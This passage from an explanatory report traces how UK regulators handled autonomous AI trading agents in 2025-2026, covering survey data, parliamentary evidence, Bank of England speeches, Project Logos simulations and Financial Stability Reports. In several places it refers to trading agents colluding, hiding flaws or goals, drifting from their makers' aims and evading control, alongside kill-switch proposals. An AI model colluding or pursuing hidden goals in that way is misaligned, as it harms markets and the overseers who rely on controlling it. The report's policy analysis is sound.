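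Large firms were also cautious. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater did not let AI decide trades by itself, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times story. Some investment managers had gone further in using AI to carry out trades. In *AI Expands Scope of Buy-Side Trading* (Lyudvig, 2026), the deputy investment chief of the asset manager Acadian describes AI-driven execution with human oversight.

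The best figures come from the survey that the Bank of England and the FCA published on 26 October 2026, the fourth in their series. Of the 196 firms that responded, 105 completed the full survey, which had detailed questions on AI agents. The table gives the shares reported in DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). The shares add up to more than 100% because one firm can use several kinds of agent.

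| What the agents do | Share of full respondents | Approximate number of firms |
|---|---|---|
| Support decisions that people make | 80% | 84 |
| Carry out actions within set rules | 46% | 48 |
| Act alone, with human approval for certain actions | 22% | 23 |
| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time | 2% | 2 |

The 2% here is a share of firms, whereas the 2% in the 2024 survey was the share of AI uses that were fully autonomous. The Bank and the FCA also warned against comparing the years directly, because the respondents and scope had changed.

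None of the four figures is specifically about trading. Firms most often used agents for office productivity and coding. Even counting their plans for the coming year, no more than 9% of firms, or about nine, expected to use agents for sensitive tasks such as executing trades, starting payments or approving outcomes for customers. Jakubowski (2026), in *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*, therefore describes the use of AI in autonomous trading and execution as limited.

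The 9% fits what the traders told Risk.net, but it doesn't measure how common AI agents are among firms that trade heavily. Banks, insurers and other financial companies all took part, and many of them have little reason to use an agent to execute trades. A few large trading firms using agents could greatly affect a market while barely changing the percentage. Executing trades is also a smaller step than choosing them, and Hall's deep trading agents would do both.

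Risk.net's Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, advise taking claims of AI adoption with "a pinch of salt", partly because there is no clear definition. This caution applies most to the 80% figure, since firms may use "agent" for anything from an office assistant to a program that acts alone. The lack of a definition could also lead to undercounting, if a firm considers its self-learning execution program an ordinary algorithm and leaves it out.

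That possibility matters because the programs in the collusion study were so simple. Traders who say that agents are a long way off may be picturing a language model that does a trader's whole job. Dou and colleagues needed only programs that learn from their profits, and they regard these as already arriving. They cite trading bots on major digital platforms and a Nasdaq order type, approved by US regulators, that uses reinforcement learning. An order type does much less than a trading agent, since it affects how the exchange handles an order and not what the customer buys. But simple learning programs could spread through the market well before anything as capable as Val or Flo.

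Of the firms that completed the survey, 94% had company-wide policies or standards for AI, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring, and a similar share reported periodic reviews. Hall had wanted managers to monitor their agents constantly. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered highly important, up from 35% in 2024. According to the 凤凰网 summary, only 24% of firms said they understood suppliers' systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on suppliers' assurances about safety.

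Three companies accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported. But firms named the amplification of cyber risk as the most significant threat that widespread AI poses to the financial system. Some 57% rated the current risk of large-scale AI-related cyber attacks as high or severe, and 80% expected it to be high or severe within one to three years.

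## Is monitoring enough? Parliament's criticism and the Bank's work in 2026

If few firms let AI agents trade on their own, the Bank of England may have time to watch how the technology develops before writing new rules. The House of Commons Treasury Committee, a cross-party group of MPs that scrutinises the Treasury and the financial regulators, thought the authorities were waiting too long. The Bank rejected the criticism in April 2026, but by the end of June a deputy governor was questioning whether existing rules were adequate for autonomous agents.

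### Hall's evidence to MPs

The MPs questioned Hall on 15 October 2025, during an inquiry into AI in financial services. Tom Mutton of the Bank and two FCA executives, Jessica Rusu and David Geale, appeared with him. Meg Hillier, the committee's chair, asked whether the authorities knew what they were looking for or were waiting for something to go wrong, according to the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025).

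Hall said AI could threaten the whole system through large institutions, through core markets such as UK government bonds, or through services such as payments. If a risk grew that large, firms and their supervisors would act first, and the FPC might then make formal recommendations. It had made none because it saw no systemic risk from the AI that firms had already adopted.

Asked about AI trading, Hall described two dangers. One was that AI traders might be so successful that most of the market quickly came to depend on one kind of model, as in his story of Val. The other was that firms might adopt a model with a hidden flaw that would emerge only when conditions changed. He thought managers could deal with a flaw by examining the model and keeping an off switch. But no single manager is responsible for the market's diversity, so the authorities would have to watch for a loss of it themselves,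 which Hall called "quite hard for us to monitor".

The admission was significant because the FPC's 2025 plan relied on monitoring. It also strengthens the case for preparing early, because Hall expected the shift to a dominant model to be very fast. He did not mention collusion, or agents that learn to profit from a crisis, to the MPs.

Hall used the 2008 crisis to explain why a model that looks safe may not be. Before the crisis, banks bundled American mortgages into securities, which received high credit ratings because borrowers in different places seemed unlikely to default together. Then borrowers across the country got into trouble at once. The firms that lost most had misjudged how likely this was and had not realised how much depended on it. An AI model might also contain a parameter that hardly matters in normal times but matters greatly in a crisis. Hall suggested using AI to search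 for the conditions in which a trading model fails, much as he had proposed in 2024.

John Grady, one of the MPs, asked whether the Bank had made contingency plans for a market crash driven by AI. Hall replied that the Bank had run a stress test of the whole financial system, but not one about AI. It could use an AI scenario in a future exercise.

The FCA's witnesses put more weight on existing rules. Geale said that his supervisors would not look inside individual models and would probably not spot a corrupt piece of data. They would look at results, such as customer complaints, and hold a named senior manager to account. This is a reasonable way to supervise a chatbot or a loan model, whose mistakes harm a firm's own customers, but it is less suited to trading agents, because their combined selling could hurt people who have never dealt with any of the firms.

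Rusu gave the best argument for waiting. Some other jurisdictions had treated AI credit decisions as high-risk, she said, but the FCA had since seen cases in which AI gave borrowers better results. If the UK had written a similar rule, it might already be reconsidering it. Hall agreed that rules based on outcomes were useful while the technology was changing, because firms knew the same expectations applied to whatever they adopted. He added that the authorities could abandon this neutral approach if a specific problem with AI required it.

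### The charge of "wait and see"

In the Treasury Committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), published on 20 January, MPs accused the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury of exposing consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm by taking a "wait-and-see" approach. More than three-quarters of UK financial firms were already using AI, including to process insurance claims and assess borrowers, according to FStech's *Treasury Committee demands AI stress tests as finance sector risks crisis*. Hillier told Reuters that she was not confident the system was ready for a major AI-related incident.

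The MPs wanted the Bank and the FCA to run AI-specific stress tests to prepare firms for AI-driven market shocks. They asked the FCA for guidance on how its rules apply to AI and what senior managers are accountable for. They also wanted the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud companies as critical third parties by the end of 2026, which would bring them under the authorities' oversight. They said the FPC should use its power to make a formal recommendation if the Treasury was too slow.

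The law firm HFW pointed out that the MPs have no power to impose legal obligations. It also reported a concern that confusion about the rules could slow firms' adoption of AI. Clearer guidance might therefore help firms use AI as well as protect their customers.

Widespread use of AI in insurance claims and lending is weak evidence about whether trading agents are dangerous. The MPs' case on trading rested more on the Bank's lack of preparation. The Bank had identified a possible AI-driven crash but had not tested for one, as Hall's evidence confirmed.

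### The Bank's reply

Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank, rejected the charge in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, a letter dated 1 April, which the MPs published on 16 April. She wrote that the Bank was actively promoting responsible adoption of AI and would "not hesitate to act when justified".

She said Bank supervisors had made AI adoption one of their priorities for 2026. The AI Consortium, the Bank and FCA's forum with industry, was studying reliance on outside suppliers, the explainability of generative AI, how AI could speed up contagion in markets, and AI's move into more sensitive uses, including trading. The FPC still believed that firms were not using advanced AI in ways that threatened the financial system, but thought the risks could grow quickly. It had asked the Bank and the FCA to do more work on agentic AI in payments and financial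 markets.

Most of these activities involve gathering or discussing information. They show that the Bank was active, but they only partly answer the complaint that it was waiting, because a regulator can study a risk for years without deciding what to do about it.

On stress tests, Breeden agreed that they were valuable and cited Hall's evidence to the MPs. But she did not promise the AI-specific test they had asked for. The Bank was instead doing three related things:

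- It was analysing scenarios for how AI investment and adoption might affect the economy and core markets, and would use the results in its wider stress tests.
- It was adding AI scenarios to its tests of how the financial system copes with cyber attacks and technical failures.
- It was working with other central banks on simulations of AI traders, to learn when they herd and make a crisis worse.

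In a scenario analysis, Bank staff might suppose that AI shares collapse and work out who would lose money. In a simulation, they build an artificial market and watch what the agents in it do. Neither method examines the agents that firms use, which Hall wanted testers to probe for misbehaviour and hidden goals. The Bank's approach may still be sensible while few such agents exist, because researchers first need to know what to look for.

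Breeden also suggested using the simulations to explore how agents' objective functions, the formulas for what they try to maximise, should take public policy into account. This resembles Hall's proposal to train agents on the regulatory rule book, which the FPC had left out of its April 2025 report. She cites Hall in her letter only on stress testing, so the letter does not show that she took this idea from him.

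Reuters reported that Hillier was pleased that the Bank was "grasping the nettle to some extent" but perplexed by the Treasury's inertia over suppliers. Lucy Rigby, a Treasury minister, told the MPs that the government expected to designate the first suppliers in 2026, but she would not name the companies under consideration. By April, the sharpest criticism therefore concerned the Treasury's oversight of suppliers more than the Bank's monitoring of trading.

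### Breeden's speech at Sintra

In June, Breeden went further than her letter. At the European Central Bank's annual forum in Sintra, Portugal, she said that regulators had not designed their frameworks for autonomous agents, and that relying on a person to oversee everything an agent does was unlikely to be realistic. She concluded that more sophisticated rules on governance and accountability might be needed.

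The Bank published Breeden's speech on 30 June, and Central Banking's *Agentic AI's 'step change' poses systemic cyber risks* reported that she spoke that day. The copy held by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, is dated 29 June.

Breeden's *Agents of change* (2026) cited the speed of AI progress as a reason for concern. The length of software tasks that the best models could complete had been doubling about every seven months in 2019 and about every four months in 2024. New models' ability to find security flaws had surprised the Bank that spring, and Breeden expected more surprises.

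On trading, she said that firms still mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. Agents that responded to a trigger in the same way could amplify price swings in a crisis, especially if their goals drifted from what their makers or the public wanted. She was combining herding and misaligned goals, which Hall had mostly explored separately through Val and Flo. The authorities now had to ask whether the financial system could "observe and contain" what agents do, as well as whether each firm used its models well.

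Containing agents requires more than monitoring, and Breeden raised the possibility of guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading across the whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Hall's kill switch in 2024 was for a manager to use on the firm's own agent. A market-wide switch could interrupt a selling spiral in which each agent is following a sensible strategy and no manager sees a reason to turn theirs off. It would also stop people who don't use AI from trading, and someone would have to decide when a fall in prices justified using it.

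Breeden presented the switch as a question for the Bank's simulation research. She did not propose a trigger for it or say who would control it. Seers (2026) listed it among the measures under consideration, which made the idea sound slightly more advanced than it was.

Her recovery proposals were about cyber attacks. She asked whether one bank should be able to take over another's basic functions during a disruption, as in a programme that Ukraine launched in 2022. Important firms might also need completely separate backup systems, or the ability to rebuild a compromised system quickly from scratch. These measures would help people make payments after an attack on their bank, but would do little to stop trading agents from herding.

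Two press accounts treated the speech as a change of policy. A report carried by Euronext called it a potential shift after years of the Bank insisting that existing frameworks were enough. The news site teiss went further, reporting that Breeden had signalled the need for bespoke AI regulation for the first time. She had said only that such frameworks "may be needed", and Hall had told MPs eight months earlier that the neutral approach was open to change. Still, the speech was a notable change of emphasis for the Bank. In October the FCA had pointed to accountable managers as the main safeguard, and Breeden now questioned how closely people could oversee agents.

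She also wanted countries to cooperate before a crisis forced them to. The Financial Stability Board, chaired by the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, had opened a consultation on 10 June about sound practices for adopting AI. Common practices could help regulators judge whether firms run their AI responsibly.

### Project Logos

The simulation research that Breeden described at Sintra is called Project Logos. The BIS launched it on 4 June 2026 with the Bank of England and Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank. The project will put agents built on large language models in charge of investment portfolios in an artificial market, according to the BIS's *Project Logos* (2026). The central banks worry that fund managers will make more similar decisions if many of them rely on the same few models.

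The researchers are building an agent-based model, a simulation in which each participant makes its own decisions and the market's behaviour results from those decisions combined. Some of the simulated asset managers will follow fixed rules and others will be language models. The researchers can compare how the two kinds interpret information, divide up their money and respond to limits over time under the same controlled conditions. They can then vary the conditions to see what makes the managers' decisions more or less alike.

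A little arithmetic shows why similarity matters so much. Suppose that 100 managers each either buy or sell £1 million of a bond, with equal chances of doing either. If they decide independently, most of the trades cancel out, and the typical imbalance between buying and selling is about £10 million. If they all make the same choice, it is £100 million. Even a modest correlation of 0.3 between each pair of managers raises the typical imbalance to about £55 million:

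√(100 + 100 × 99 × 0.3) ≈ 55

No manager in this example trades more than before. A supervisor who checked them one at a time would see no change, even though the market would have to absorb more than five times the usual imbalance.

The BIS also plans to study whether the agents amplify price moves under stress and whether interventions can change their behaviour. These aims make Logos a closer test of Hall's herding argument than the Federal Reserve experiments, which mainly tested whether a model copied other traders. Logos could detect managers that never copy one another but still trade the same way because they share a model.

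The announced design is less relevant to Flo because its agents allocate portfolios, whereas Flo would trade rapidly by predicting and influencing its rivals. Studying collusion is not among the project's stated aims. The mutual-fund experiment by Anand and colleagues also suggests that a language model that chooses investments may behave quite differently from a network that has learned to trade through trial and reward.

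The project is due to produce a working prototype and a report on how the agents behave. The BIS lists it as ongoing and has given no results on the project's page, so it does not yet support either side of the argument about herding. It matters to the dispute with MPs mainly because the Bank had begun to experiment with trading agents before they were common, and so was doing more than waiting to see what happened.

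### Hall's speech in November 2026

Hall returned to the subject on 11 November 2026, seven weeks before the end of his term on the FPC. The Bank of England's *Speeches* lists the talk as "Principals and Agents", given at a workshop on quantitative finance run by the investment firm CFM and Imperial College London. According to Jakubowski's summary, Hall warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity provision. Collusion and amplification had been central to his 2024 speech. He had not raised collusion with the MPs in 2025, but his return to it suggests that he had not dropped that part of the argument.

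### The Financial Stability Reports

The FPC's two regular assessments in 2026 gave AI far more space than Hall's warnings about trading alone would have required. The Bank of England's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026) had two sections on AI, totalling 30 pages. One covered the financing of AI companies and the effects on the economy. The other was mainly about cyber risk, with no more than three pages on other dangers.

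The section on financing covered a danger that Hall had told MPs was more imminent than AI trading. AI companies were borrowing heavily to build infrastructure, and investors' hopes for future profits had pushed up the companies' share prices. If investors lost confidence, prices could fall sharply. The FPC thought the fall might be worse because of borrowing, the concentration of money in a few companies, and investors who had all bought because prices were rising. This is amplification in Hall's sense, but people can cause it without using AI to trade.

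On cyber risk, the FPC judged that the latest AI models could find and exploit software flaws at greater scale and in multi-stage attacks. Firms would have to repair flaws faster and more often, and a rushed repair can break a system. The FPC urged firms to act on a joint statement on these models that the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury issued in May. It also wanted firms and authorities to reconsider whether they could recover from a severe attack.

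The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* of 26 November 2026 came closer to Hall's concerns about control. The FPC wrote that recent incidents had shown how hard it was to align and control "both individual agents and multi-agent dynamics". Multi-agent dynamics matter because agents can do harm together even if each works as its maker intended, as in the selling spiral Hall described.

In its summary, however, the FPC connected these incidents to cyber and operational risk and to firms' dependence on the same technologies and suppliers, but not to trading. That emphasis fits the October survey, in which firms also put cyber risk first.

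The FPC had also become more worried about how companies were financing AI. It described the arrangements as increasingly complex, circular and opaque. Financing is circular when, for example, a chip maker invests in a company that uses the money to buy its chips. If that company fails, the chip maker loses an investment and a customer. The FPC thought such links made it more likely that trouble in one part of the financial system would spread to others.

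In 2026, after war broke out in the Middle East, hedge funds cutting their borrowing amplified swings in UK government bond yields and later contributed to a rise in French yields. The FPC could trace these episodes partly because it tracks how much hedge funds borrow against bonds. The same data would be little help in spotting an agent like Flo before it acted.
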